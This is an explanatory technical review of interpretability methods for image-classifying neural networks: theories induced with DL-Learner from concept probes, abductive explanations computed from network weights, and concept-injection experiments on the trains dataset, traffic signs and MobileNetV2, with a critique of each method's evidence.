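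The last row of the table is there to distinguish X from the type B output. When P is off, the two always have the same value, so the output unit could be mistaken for X. They differ only when a passenger train is not also a long freight train, in which case X should be absent and the output should still be "yes".

In two of the rows, the value of X is inconsistent with the values of L and F, which never happens in a picture of a train. The type B network never encountered such a state in training, so it might respond erratically even if it normally follows the axiom. A wrong output in those rows is therefore harder to interpret than one after switching off L or F alone, which leaves a combination that does occur in pictures. A researcher should report how often each prediction holds, because a single average could hide the fact that a network responds correctly to L and F but has no state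 corresponding to X.

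## Can the theory be taken from the network instead of chosen beforehand?

The five conditions test an axiom that people wrote before looking inside the network. If the axiom fails, a researcher has to think of another one and test it. Two lines of research start from the network instead. In one, researchers search for definitions that fit both the network's outputs and the concepts read from its activations. In the other, they translate the network's weights into logic, so that the network serves as the theory.

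### Learning definitions from activations and outputs

Induction is the search for general statements that account for a set of examples. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, applied it to the three trains networks. They kept the mapping networks from the 2021 method but no longer assumed the ontology's axioms. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a mapping network for each concept on a list that people have drawn up, and drop the concepts that it cannot read accurately enough. The cut-off was 90%.
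2. Show the main network a few thousand pictures, and record its output and the outputs of the mapping networks for each.
3. Let a program search for a definition of the main network's output in terms of the remaining concepts.
4. Use this definition in place of the ontology to justify individual outputs.

The program was DL-Learner, which searches for description-logic expressions that cover a set of positive examples and exclude a set of negative ones. Fulde (2023), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, a seminar review with the same title as the paper, states formally what the search has to achieve. Let BK, the background knowledge, be the set of facts that the mapping networks report, such as LongTrain(i₁). Let Pos contain TypeB(x) for every picture x to which the main network answers yes, and let Neg contain TypeB(x) for every picture to which it answers no. The induced theory H must then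 satisfy

BK ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in Pos, and BK ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in Neg.

For the train i₁, BK contains LongTrain(i₁) and FreightTrain(i₁), and Pos contains TypeB(i₁). The definition TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain fails because TypeB(i₁) does not follow from it. The definition TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ (LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain) passes for this picture and is then tested on the next one.

BK contains only positive facts, so a definition that includes a negation can work only if the program treats a missing fact as false.

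Pos and Neg come from the network's outputs, not the correct labels, so the theory is meant to reproduce the network's mistakes. This is an advantage over a theory chosen beforehand. If a fault fixes the type B network's final unit at "yes", the 2021 justification for i₁ stays the same, but induction would give TypeB ≡ ⊤, where ⊤ is the concept that covers everything. A reader would see at once that the network no longer distinguishes between trains.

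A theory rarely satisfies the condition for every picture, so Ferreira and colleagues measured how close each one came. They used two scores:

- Fidelity to the network is the share of test pictures on which the theory, applied to the mapping networks' outputs, gives the same answer as the main network.
- Fidelity to the labels is the share on which the theory, applied to the dataset's own concept labels, gives the dataset's own type label.

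The second score involves neither the main network nor the mapping networks. It shows only whether the induced definition is true of the trains.

### The extra condition in type B

The first experiment used the same 11 concepts as the 2021 comparison of relevant and irrelevant concepts. DL-Learner searched for definitions on 3,000 pictures, and another 1,000 served as the test. Over 20 repetitions, these definitions came up most often:

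- TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain
- TypeB ≡ (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain)
- TypeC ≡ MixedTrain ⊔ RuralTrain

The average fidelity to the networks was 99.72% for type A, 98.71% for type B and 99.33% for type C. Fidelity to the labels was higher, between 99.52% and 99.92%. DL-Learner recovered the ontology's definitions of types A and C without being given them, using about three of the 11 concepts for each type.

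Its definition of type B has an extra condition, ¬EmptyTrain. Fulde calls the result a subclass of the ontology's type B, because a train must meet one more requirement to qualify. In the pictures, however, every passenger train meets that requirement, because an empty train has only empty wagons behind its locomotive and a passenger train has at least one car with a circle in it. PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain therefore covers the same pictures as PassengerTrain.

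The condition could still affect the score, because mapping networks make mistakes. In 2021 the mapping network that read PassengerTrain from the type B network was wrong on about one picture in twenty. Suppose it detects a passenger train in a picture of an empty train, and the main network correctly outputs "not type B". Without the extra condition, the theory would give "type B" and its score would drop. With the condition, a correct reading of EmptyTrain would prevent this. The condition would then be correcting for the mapping network's mistake, which doesn't show that the main network performs the same step.

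One could check this by deleting ¬EmptyTrain and computing the fidelity again on the same pictures. Another experiment comes close to this test. DL-Learner was given six concepts that describe whole trains, including EmptyTrain, and defined type B as LongFreightTrain ⊔ PassengerTrain. This definition's average fidelity to the network was 98.82%, compared with 98.71% for the longer one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison isn't exact, because the shorter definition relies on a mapping network for LongFreightTrain, but it suggests that ¬EmptyTrain contributes very little. Testing whether the type B network itself checks for emptiness would require changing that concept in its activations.

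### Other concepts, other theories

Ferreira and colleagues then offered DL-Learner ten concepts about wagons, such as having a reinforced car or at least three wagons. The most frequent definitions now looked quite different from the ontology's, as Leite and colleagues showed in their talk:

- TypeA ≡ (∃has.PassengerCar ⊔ ¬∃has.FreightWagon) ⊓ (∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊔ ¬∃has.PassengerCar)
- TypeB ≡ ∃has.(LongWagon ⊓ PassengerCar) ⊔ ((≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊓ (≥ 2 has.FreightWagon))
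- TypeC ≡ ∃has.EmptyWagon ⊓ (¬∃has.LongWagon ⊔ ((≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊓ ∃has.PassengerCar))

For any train with wagons, the definition of type A is equivalent to WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain, although it contains neither concept. If a train has a passenger car, the first bracket holds and the second requires a reinforced car, so the train is a war train. If it has no passenger car, the second bracket holds and the first rules out freight, so every wagon is empty.

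The other two definitions do differ from the ontology. Under the ontology, a train with two short passenger cars is of type B, and so is a train whose only wagons are two long freight wagons. The induced definition of type B excludes both. The induced definition of type C is too broad, because it includes a train made up entirely of short, empty wagons, which is of type A under the ontology.

These faults had little effect on the scores. The table gives the average fidelity to the network with each set of concepts. The last column comes from a test, described below, that used a poor set of five concepts.

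| Main network | 11 mixed concepts | 6 train concepts | 10 wagon concepts | 5 insufficient concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 99.72% | 99.76% | 94.55% | 50.16% |
| Type B | 98.71% | 98.82% | 97.50% | 92.53% |
| Type C | 99.33% | 99.46% | 98.16% | 76.78% |

The 94.55% average for type A includes some bad runs. The reported variation is ±10.14 points over 20 repetitions. If that figure is a standard deviation, at least one run scored below 77%, since no run can score above 100%. The logically sound definition above was the most frequent result, but the search did not always find one as good.

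For type B, the definitions built from wagon concepts matched the labels on 96.73% of pictures, while the network is right on about 99%. So the network evidently gets some trains right that the definitions get wrong, and it must be responding to something they omit. A reader could overlook this because the fidelity is high, at 97.50%, and the average doesn't show which trains are affected.

DL-Learner can only combine the concepts it receives, so it can't put LongFreightTrain in the definition if it is offered only wagon concepts. Finding LongFreightTrain in an induced theory is therefore weak evidence that the network has a corresponding intermediate step.

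The search also cannot distinguish between equivalent theories such as theories 1 and 2, because both meet the condition equally well. Ferreira and colleagues used a search algorithm biased towards short theories, so it would tend to return P ⊔ (L ⊓ F) rather than the longer (P ⊔ L) ⊓ (P ⊔ F). That choice would result from the algorithm's bias, not from the activations.

### When the concepts are insufficient

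If almost any set of concepts yielded a theory with high fidelity, a high score would mean little. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by drawing 20 random sets of five concepts. With these sets, average fidelity to the networks fell to 72.6%, and fidelity to the labels fell to 71.9%.

Leite and colleagues tried a set of concepts containing LongFreightTrain, ∃has.LongWagon, ∃has.PassengerCar, having at least three wagons and having at least two passenger cars. None of these concepts can identify an empty train or a reinforced car, both of which matter for type A. DL-Learner returned TypeA ≡ ⊤, which classifies every train as type A and is right half the time on a balanced set of pictures. A researcher can tell from this score that something is missing.

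The warning was much fainter for type B. From the same five concepts, DL-Learner produced the definition

TypeB ≡ (≥ 3 has.Wagon) ⊔ LongFreightTrain.

This definition leaves out passengers, so a train of three empty wagons counts as type B. The average fidelity to the type B network was still 92.53%, apparently because trains with three or more wagons are usually type B in these pictures. Someone who saw this definition without the ontology for comparison might well have accepted it as a decent account of the network.

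A low score is also ambiguous, because the theory's concepts may be wrong for the network or the mapping networks may detect the right concepts inaccurately. With the original 11 concepts, Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of pictures used to train each mapping network from 50 to 1,200. Fidelity to the main network increased with the mapping networks' accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82.

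### Labels in place of mapping networks

DL-Learner could also search for definitions using the dataset's concept labels instead of activations. If it found the same theories that way, the mapping networks would add nothing. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues altered the pictures so that one fact about the output had two equally good indicators.

They added four traffic signals to each picture, at the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. A signal was on if it contained a symbol. Whenever at least one top signal was on, at least one bottom signal was on too, and vice versa. They then trained 50 main networks to detect whether any signal was on. A network could do this perfectly using only the top of the picture or only the bottom.

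With the dataset's labels, DL-Learner returned the same definition for all 50 networks:

On ≡ BottomLeftOn ⊔ BottomRightOn.

The labels fit the top pair just as well, so the choice between the pairs presumably came from the search procedure. With mapping networks, the definition named the two bottom signals for 42% of the networks, the two top signals for 22%, and some other combination for the remaining 36%.

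This is the best evidence in the study that induction reflects something about the individual network. The pictures and the task were the same throughout, so the differences had to come from the main networks or from the mapping networks trained on them. A likely reason is that a network that ignores the top signals keeps little information about them, so mapping networks detect them less accurately and definitions that use them fit less well.

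Fulde goes further and writes that 22% of the networks learned to classify by considering only the top signals. That conclusion needs another test, because a network might contain readable information about the top signals while relying on the bottom ones, and retraining the mapping networks might change the definition for the same main network. An easy check here is to make pictures that break the rule, with only top signals on. A network should output yes for these pictures if it relies on the top signals and no if it relies on the bottom ones.

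### Rule extraction with background knowledge

The idea of deriving rules from a trained network is much older than mapping networks, and some researchers had already combined it with background knowledge. In a talk about work with Sarker and others, Hitzler (2017) described a plan to link a network's inputs and outputs to ontologies and other structured data from the web, then run DL-Learner to generate a theory of the network's input-output behaviour. *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* came out of this work and cites a paper from the same year by Labaf, Hitzler and Evans on using background knowledge to extract propositional rules, which relate simple true-or-false statements.

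In this approach, the facts describe the input instead of the activations, much like the dataset's labels in the traffic-signal test. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite make the same criticism of a more recent rule-extraction algorithm that uses additional concept labels. They argue that because those labels only annotate the data, nothing guarantees that the resulting rules are faithful to the network's internal classification process.

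Background knowledge can also make extracted rules less definite. In the traffic signals, a top signal is on exactly when a bottom signal is on. Adding this as an axiom makes the rules "On if a top signal is on" and "On if a bottom signal is on" interchangeable, because it rules out any picture on which they disagree. Without the axiom, a researcher could in principle tell them apart by finding such a picture.

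### How much still comes from people

With induction, people no longer choose the axioms, but they still choose the concepts and label the pictures for those concepts. They also choose the logical language, the 90% cut-off, the preference for short theories and which activations the mapping networks read.

Fulde thinks the last choice deserved more attention. Early layers of an image network typically respond to lines and curves, and later layers to more complex shapes. Suppose someone wants to explain how a network recognises aeroplanes and trains a mapping network for "wing" on an early layer. The lines in a wing also occur in conference tables and canopies, so the mapping network may fall below the cut-off, and the concept would be left out of the theory even if the main network uses it in later layers. A more powerful mapping network might recognise wings from those lines, but Fulde warns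 that this could introduce false assumptions about what the main network computes.

He also doubts that the results would carry over to ordinary photographs. The trains are built from a few features, almost all either present or absent, which makes them unusually easy to separate. Networks that distinguish thousands of things would need labels for many concepts, and even experts might not know which ones to try.

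The researchers have described their result in different ways. The 2022 abstract reports evidence that the theories are faithful to the representations the networks have learned. Leite ended a talk with the narrower claim that they are faithful to the network's classifications. In 2025, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite still described the theories as faithful to the internal classification process, but added that the method "mostly captures correlations between the concepts of interest and the model's output". They considered it unsuitable for predicting what a network would do if a concept were changed.

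The more cautious description fits the evidence. High fidelity to the network is evidence that the theory agrees with the network and that its concepts can be read from the network's activations, because the theory derives the network's output from concepts that mapping networks extract from those activations. It does not show that the network uses those concepts.

### Using the weights as axioms

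The second approach takes the theory directly from the trained network, which is already a precise mathematical object, instead of guessing it from examples. The network's weights can be written as constraints, and a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, can then prove statements about the network. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* presents this as an alternative to heuristic methods, which most researchers use for neural networks but which don't guarantee quality. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) similarly criticizes most work on explainable AI for lacking rigour.

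Many networks use units that compute a weighted sum t of their inputs, plus a constant, and output t if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One can describe such a unit with two numbers, its output y and a remainder s:

t = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, and at least one of y and s is 0.

If t is 3, the only solution is y = 3 and s = 0. If t is −2, the only solution is y = 0 and s = 2. In both cases y equals the unit's output. Writing such constraints for every unit gives a formula M that describes the whole network.

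Now take an input v with features v₁, …, vₙ, to which the network gives the output c. A set S of features is sufficient for this output if

M ∪ {xᵢ = vᵢ : i ∈ S} ⊨ (output = c).

In other words, the output stays at c as long as the features in S keep their values, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. The name comes from abduction, reasoning from an outcome back to facts that would explain it.

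The definition closely resembles the 2021 definition of a justification, since both require a minimal set that entails the output. But in the 2021 method, people supplied the axioms that link the facts to the output. Here the link is M, which consists of the network's own weights. Minimizing the set can remove only facts about the input, never any part of M.

### The majority of three bits

A small example shows what such an explanation contains. The majority function takes three bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and outputs 1 if at least two of them are 1. A single-unit network can compute it by adding the bits and outputting 1 if the sum exceeds 1.5. For the input (1, 1, 0), the output is 1.

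To find an abductive explanation, a solver can start with all three features and try to release them one at a time:

1. Release x₃ and keep x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. The possible inputs are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the output is 1 for both. So x₃ is unnecessary.
2. Release x₂ as well and keep only x₁ = 1. The input (1, 0, 0) is now possible, and its output is 0. So x₂ has to stay.
3. Release x₁ instead and keep only x₂ = 1. The input (0, 1, 0) has the output 0, so x₁ has to stay too.

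The explanation is {x₁, x₂}. It is the only minimal set that works for this input, because fixing x₃ = 0 and only one of the other two bits still allows an input with a single 1.

Suppose someone now adds a piece of background knowledge, that x₁ implies x₂. In the inputs that can actually occur, x₂ is then always 1 when x₁ is. The table lists the four inputs with x₁ = 1:

| Input | Majority | Possible if x₁ implies x₂? |
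|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | No |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | No |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | Yes |

The constraint excludes (1, 0, 0), the only input with x₁ = 1 and output 0, so {x₁} is now sufficient for output 1. The bit x₂ alone is still insufficient, because (0, 1, 0) satisfies the constraint and its output is 0. The explanation has gone from two features to one, although the network has not changed.

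Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) describe formal explanations as succinct reasons for a prediction, and background knowledge can make them more succinct. But the shorter explanation is reliable only if the constraint holds. If (1, 0, 0) occurs despite the constraint, the explanation {x₁} implies an output of 1, but the network gives 0. In an extreme case, someone could assume that at least two of the three bits are always 1. That assumption alone would guarantee an output of 1, so the explanation would be the empty set.

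So these explanations can use background theory too, but only to restrict which inputs are possible. The weights still determine what the network does with each input.

### Exact about the function, silent about the steps

An abductive explanation is a proof, given its assumptions. It would also expose the faulty type B network that always answers "yes". No feature is needed to guarantee that output, so the explanation would be empty.

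However, the proof covers only which inputs lead to which outputs. The single unit above finds the majority by adding. Another network could check each of the three pairs of bits and output 1 if both bits in some pair are 1. For (1, 1, 0), the explanation {x₁, x₂} seems to describe this second network, which finds that x₁ and x₂ are both 1. But the single unit has the same explanation, even though it doesn't check pairs.

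The two networks have different weights, so their formulas M differ, and the solver does different calculations to prove that {x₁, x₂} is sufficient. None of these differences appear in the result, because the definition of an abductive explanation refers only to the input features and the output, and the hidden units occur only in the proof.

Likewise, if the imagined type B networks built on theory 1, theory 2 and the lookup table took P, L and F as inputs, the explanation for i₁ would be {L, F} for all three.

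The real trains networks pose a further difficulty because their inputs are pixels. A colour picture of 152 by 152 pixels consists of 69,312 numbers, and an abductive explanation would be a list of those that guarantee the output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite point out that people instead expect to be told, for example, that a train is a freight train because it has a freight wagon and no passenger car. The weights don't contain these terms, so someone would have to bring the concepts back in with labels and mapping networks.

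Leite and colleagues' talk shows one way to combine the two approaches. Induction first produces a theory about concepts, and an abduction system then uses that theory to explain a single output. The explanation uses words that people understand, but the proof is about the induced theory, not the network. On the pictures where the two disagree, such as the 1.29% for type B in the first experiment, a valid derivation can explain an output that the network did not give.

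### Limits of size

Exact proofs can also take a lot of computation. Each unit of the kind described above has two cases, one where it outputs the sum and one where it outputs 0. The number of possible combinations can double with each added unit, so ten units can have 1,024, and the type A network has about two million units. In the worst case, a solver may have to consider a large share of the combinations.

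Much current work therefore tries to shrink the problem before the solver starts. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, calculate bounds on each unit's values and use them to simplify the constraints. If the bounds show, for example, that a unit's sum can never be negative, only one of its two cases remains. They still describe logic-based methods as often computationally demanding, especially for large networks. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, divide the possible inputs into slices, which reduces the time needed for an explanation by up to 40%. They are also still concerned about scalability, and a 40% reduction is small when one more unit can double the number of cases.

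## When a concept is changed inside the network, do the axioms predict what follows?

In October 2025, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite switched concepts on and off in the type A network, a step they call concept injection, and compared the results with what the axioms require. This tested whether the network uses those concepts to compute its output, which neither an induced theory nor a proof from the weights shows.

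Injection changes the network's activations and leaves the picture unchanged. Altering the picture instead, for instance by drawing a circle into a wagon, could cause the network to misread it, and the output then wouldn't show how the network treats a passenger car that it has detected. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite took the idea of injection from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of chosen nerve cells and learn what they do.

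### How concept injection works

Suppose the concept is ∃has.ReinforcedCar. A researcher collects 200 pictures of trains with a reinforced car and 200 of trains without one, then takes four steps:

1. **Score every unit.** The researcher records a unit's activations on all the pictures and estimates two curves, f₁ for how its values are distributed when the concept is present and f₀ for when it is absent. The unit's sensitivity is r = 1 − ∫ min(f₁(x), f₀(x)) dx. The integral is the area that the two curves share, so r is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap at all.
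2. **Select units.** Every unit with a sensitivity above a threshold counts as a concept neuron. The researcher starts with a strict threshold and lowers it until 15 further units bring no improvement on a validation set, which is a fifth of the pictures.
3. **Compute two values per unit.** These are the unit's median activation when the concept is present and its median when the concept is absent.
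4. **Inject.** While the network processes a new picture, the researcher overwrites each selected unit with one of its two medians and lets the rest of the network carry on.

For example, if a unit's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the concept is absent and between 0.9 and 1.9 when it is present, the two density curves share an area of 0.1, so the unit's sensitivity score is 0.9.

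De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also tried two other sensitivity scores and two other ways of choosing the injected values. Using medians with the overlap score gave the expected output in 98.0% of cases while changing an average of 16 of about two million units.

As in the 2021 experiments, concepts relevant to the network's task were much easier to find. The 20 most sensitive units had average scores of 0.87 to 0.96 for the four relevant concepts, but only 0.22 to 0.32 for long wagons, open roofs and long freight trains. MixedTrain, also irrelevant to type A, reached 0.67. Every mixed train has a passenger car, so units that respond to passenger cars will also partly separate mixed trains from others. A high score therefore doesn't show that a unit responds only to that concept.

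### Does the output change when it should?

For each of the four relevant concepts, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used the ontology to sort test pictures into four sets, according to whether adding or removing the concept should change the output. The table gives the percentage of pictures on which the network did what they expected:

| Concept | Units changed | Added, output should stay | Added, output should change | Removed, output should stay | Removed, output should change |
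|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmptyTrain | 14 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| ∃has.PassengerCar | 21 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 | 91.0 |
| ∃has.ReinforcedCar | 18 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 92.0 |
| WarTrain | 11 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

The pictures on which the output should stay the same help rule out the explanation that any disturbance of these units flips the output. For example, removing EmptyTrain should change the output for an empty train to "not type A" but leave a war train classified as type A. An injection that only pushed the output towards "no" would give the wrong result on the war trains.

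Adding EmptyTrain or WarTrain is a weaker test. Both concepts are directly below TypeA in the ontology, so the expected output is "yes" for every picture. Units that only pushed the output towards "yes" would therefore pass.

Reinforced cars and passenger cars are more informative because neither is enough on its own to make a train a war train. *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2023), which reports an earlier version of the experiments, shows this most clearly because it separates the pictures by their original type. Among trains outside type A, adding a reinforced car should change the output only if the train has a passenger car. The network changed its output in 99.2% of the cases where it should have and kept it in 98.5% of the others. Adding a passenger car should change the output only if the train has a reinforced car. The network changed its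 output in 99.9% of those cases and kept it in 98.6% of the others.

A network that combines the two concepts with an "and" should behave this way. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an axiom predicts the effects of a change, although the test treats the axiom as a full definition of a war train, when it only gives a sufficient condition. Because the evidence concerns only the output, it doesn't show that the network computes WarTrain along the way, which is part of the criterion for following an axiom.

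When a concept is removed, the ontology doesn't always determine the correct output. For example, a war train might carry passengers but no freight. If its passenger cars become empty wagons, the whole train is empty and stays in type A. If freight replaces the passengers, the train is neither a war train nor an empty train, so it no longer belongs to type A. The axioms allow both, so someone has to decide what replaces the passengers. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite state only that they reasoned with the ontology.

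The choice could affect the worst result of the 2023 version. For type A trains that should have stayed type A without passenger cars, the network gave the expected output in only 74.5% of cases. In 2023, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suspected that the network had learned a spurious correlation. In 2025, they inspected the pictures behind the weaker results for passenger cars and attributed those results to a missing connection between passenger cars and empty trains.

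### Traffic signs and a dog's face

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite repeated the experiment on photographs of German traffic signs. They trained a network to distinguish four types of sign and injected two concepts, a black symbol and a black band. Adding a symbol to a "road closed" sign should produce one of the other prohibitory signs, and adding a band should produce the sign that ends all restrictions. The outputs matched these expectations in 91.4% to 99.3% of cases for the symbol and 94.7% to 100% for the band.

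An arbitrary disturbance is less likely to produce the right output when there are four possible outputs than when there are two. But changing the symbol concept required changes to 148 units, which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute to the variety of symbols on prohibitory signs.

They also tested MobileNetV2, an existing network that recognises a thousand kinds of object, on photographs of the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed of dog. Covering the dogs' faces reduced the network's accuracy from 70% to 36%. Injecting the concept of a ridgeback's face into the covered pictures raised it to 64%. However, all these pictures show ridgebacks, so any injection that favoured the ridgeback output would have improved the result. Injecting the face into pictures of other breeds would show whether the network combines it with other features, such as body shape.

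### One axiom, two tests

All these results compare an injected concept with the final output. In their most direct test of the theory, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also examined how two concepts inside the type A network affect each other, using the statement that empty trains have no passenger cars.

This statement isn't an axiom of the ontology but follows from several, which de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues list in full with the dataset:

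1. EmptyTrain ≡ ∀has.(EmptyWagon ⊔ Locomotive) ⊓ ∃has.EmptyWagon
2. EmptyWagon ⊓ PassengerCar ⊑ ⊥
3. EmptyWagon ⊔ PassengerCar ⊔ FreightWagon ≡ Wagon
4. Wagon ⊓ Locomotive ⊑ ⊥

Suppose an empty train had a passenger car. By 1, this car would be an empty wagon or a locomotive. By 2, it can't be an empty wagon. By 3, it is a wagon, so by 4 it can't be a locomotive either. So an empty train can't have a passenger car.

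One can write that empty trains have no passenger cars as EmptyTrain ⊑ ¬∃has.PassengerCar, or equivalently that trains with passenger cars are not empty, as ∃has.PassengerCar ⊑ ¬EmptyTrain. A reasoner that accepts one must accept the other.

To test the statement in the type A network, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a mapping network for each concept, both about 99% accurate. They then injected each concept in turn and used the other concept's mapping network to see how the reading changed:

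| Pictures | Injected concept | What the ontology requires | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trains with passenger cars | EmptyTrain | The passenger-car reading turns to "absent" | 95.6% |
| 1,000 empty trains | ∃has.PassengerCar | The EmptyTrain reading turns to "absent" | 2% |

They concluded that the network had captured that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that a train with a passenger car isn't empty. This is odd as a description of what the network has learned, because the two statements are logically equivalent. It makes sense only as a description of causes, since one concept can affect another without being affected by it.

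Suppose a thermostat ensures that whenever a room is cold, its heater is on. Then whenever the heater is off, the room isn't cold. These two statements are equivalent when nobody interferes, but only the first correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. Opening a window in winter makes the room cold, and the thermostat turns the heater on, but unplugging the heater doesn't warm the room. Similarly, the statement about empty trains gives one prediction about injecting EmptyTrain and another about injecting a passenger car, and a researcher has to test both.

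A justification can be faithful even if the network fails one of the two tests. Each layer feeds only later layers, so units that represent passenger cars can influence later units that represent empty trains, but not the reverse. Justifications usually run in the same direction, deriving the kind of train from its wagons. The important prediction is therefore that a passenger car makes EmptyTrain false, and this prediction failed in 98% of cases.

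### Did the network make the inference, or the mapping network?

The 95.6% success in the other direction also needs an explanation. In the 2023 version, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite found that the units for more abstract concepts were concentrated in later layers. EmptyTrain is more abstract than the passenger-car concept, so its units probably come after the passenger-car units. If they do, injecting EmptyTrain can't change the passenger-car units, and something else must explain the success.

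The mapping network may have made the inference. In ordinary pictures, an active EmptyTrain unit is strong evidence that there are no passengers. A mapping network for passenger cars can learn to use that evidence even if the main network never does.

Suppose p is 1 when the main network's passenger-car units are active and 0 otherwise, and let e be defined the same way for its EmptyTrain units. Nothing in the main network connects these two groups of units. One mapping network outputs "passenger car" if p − 2e is above 0.5, and the other outputs "empty train" if e is above 0.5.

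| Case | p | e | p − 2e | Passenger car? | Empty train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train with passengers | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Empty train | 0 | 1 | −2 | No | Yes |
| Train with freight only | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Train with passengers, EmptyTrain injected | 1 | 1 | −1 | No | Yes |
| Empty train, passenger car injected | 1 | 1 | −1 | No | Yes |

Both mapping networks are right about every ordinary picture, but injecting EmptyTrain always removes the passenger-car reading, while injecting a passenger car never removes the EmptyTrain reading. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite observed nearly the same pattern, yet this network doesn't relate the two concepts. The pattern arises because both injections lead to the same internal state, where the mapping networks' readings favour EmptyTrain.

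Whether this happened depends on which activations the mapping networks took as input, and the 2025 paper doesn't specify them. In 2021, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used all the fully connected layers by default, which would include most of the units they later injected. But two activations were enough to detect EmptyTrain in 2021, and if a few units identify empty trains that well, a mapping network probably wouldn't learn to use the passenger-car units.

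To help decide, a researcher could inject a passenger car into empty trains and read back the same concept. In the example above, the reading would stay at "absent" despite the injection, so a reading of "present" would count against this explanation. A researcher could also retrain the mapping networks on layers after all the injected units, so that those networks could detect the change only through its effect on the main network.

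### Other explanations of the 2%

The position of the units might also explain the failure. If the mapping network for EmptyTrain reads an earlier layer than the one with the passenger-car units, the injection can't affect its output. The result would then be close to 0% even in a network that infers from a passenger car that the train isn't empty.

The injection may also have been incomplete. A network may store the same information in several places, and units just below the threshold keep their original values. The later layers would then receive conflicting information about passengers and might rely on the unchanged units.

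The outputs give some independent support for de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's reading of the 2%. Adding a passenger car to an empty train without a reinforced car should move it out of type A. If EmptyTrain remains active and the network relies on it, the output will wrongly stay at "type A". De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite noticed that failures with passenger cars, which don't depend on a mapping network, seemed to involve this relation. However, the 92.8% score combines such trains with others. Scoring empty trains separately would test the missing connection without a probe.

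The evidence that a passenger car fails to switch off EmptyTrain is thus somewhat better than the evidence that EmptyTrain switches off passenger cars.

### Are the injected activations natural?

An experiment on how a network ordinarily works should keep the network in states that could ordinarily occur. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of methods for changing activations often fail to do this.

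Concept injection can violate it even when every injected value is typical. Suppose two units are both at 0 when a train has no passenger car. When it has one, their values are 2 and 6 in half of the pictures and 6 and 2 in the other half. Each unit perfectly separates pictures with a passenger car from pictures without one, and each unit's median over the pictures with one is 4. Injecting both medians produces the pair 4 and 4, which never occurs naturally. A later layer might respond to this pair in a way that reveals nothing about passenger cars.

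One can check for unnatural activations automatically. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score the answers of language models, measures how far a changed activation vector a lies from the usual ones:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where μ is the average of the normal activations and Σ describes how they vary together. The library flags a change if D exceeds 2, and treats it as a serious problem if it also has a considerable effect on the result.

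This check would catch many strange states but not the one in the example. If half of the pictures show a passenger car, the average is (2, 2), each unit has a variance of 6, and their covariance is 2. The distance of (4, 4) is then 1, well within the limit. The check misses this state because the formula describes the normal activations as a single cloud, and (4, 4) lies in a gap within it.

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, change activations in a way that stays closer to the original. They train a probe q on one layer of a network and then search for new activations z′ that minimise

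λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).

Here z is the original activation vector and c′ is the desired set of concepts. L measures how much the probe's reading differs from c′, d is the distance between the old and new activations, and λ sets the balance between L and d. In one example, a network mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter. Correcting concepts such as "fierce" and "timid" in this way changes the output to "grizzly bear".

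A small change may change the probe's output without changing everything that the network uses. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tested an older technique that also relies on a probe to choose the new values. With units selected by the overlap score, it produced the expected output in 89.7% of cases, compared with 98.0% for medians. In 2023 they attributed its weaker results to redundancy, since the probe learns to detect the concept from a few units and the technique may leave most of the others unchanged. A researcher therefore has to choose between changing too little and creating a state that the network has never been in.

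A test of whether two concepts exclude each other can't avoid this problem entirely. It has to activate one concept while the picture activates the other, and no ordinary picture activates both.

### Tuning on the expected answers

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's method of choosing the units also introduces a circularity. They set the threshold for a concept by comparing the network's outputs on the validation pictures with the outputs expected after adding or removing the concept. For the trains, those expected outputs come from the ontology. They then tested whether injecting the chosen units made the network's outputs agree with the same ontology.

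Suppose one threshold selects 15 units and another selects 30, and both groups separate pictures with a passenger car from those without. If changing the 15 units produces the outputs that the ontology requires and changing the 30 does not, the procedure keeps the 15. The failure with 30 units might be evidence against the axioms, but the procedure treats it as evidence that the threshold was wrong. A high score therefore supports the claim that some group of sensitive units behaves as the ontology requires, but gives less support to the claim that the network's own representation of the concept does.

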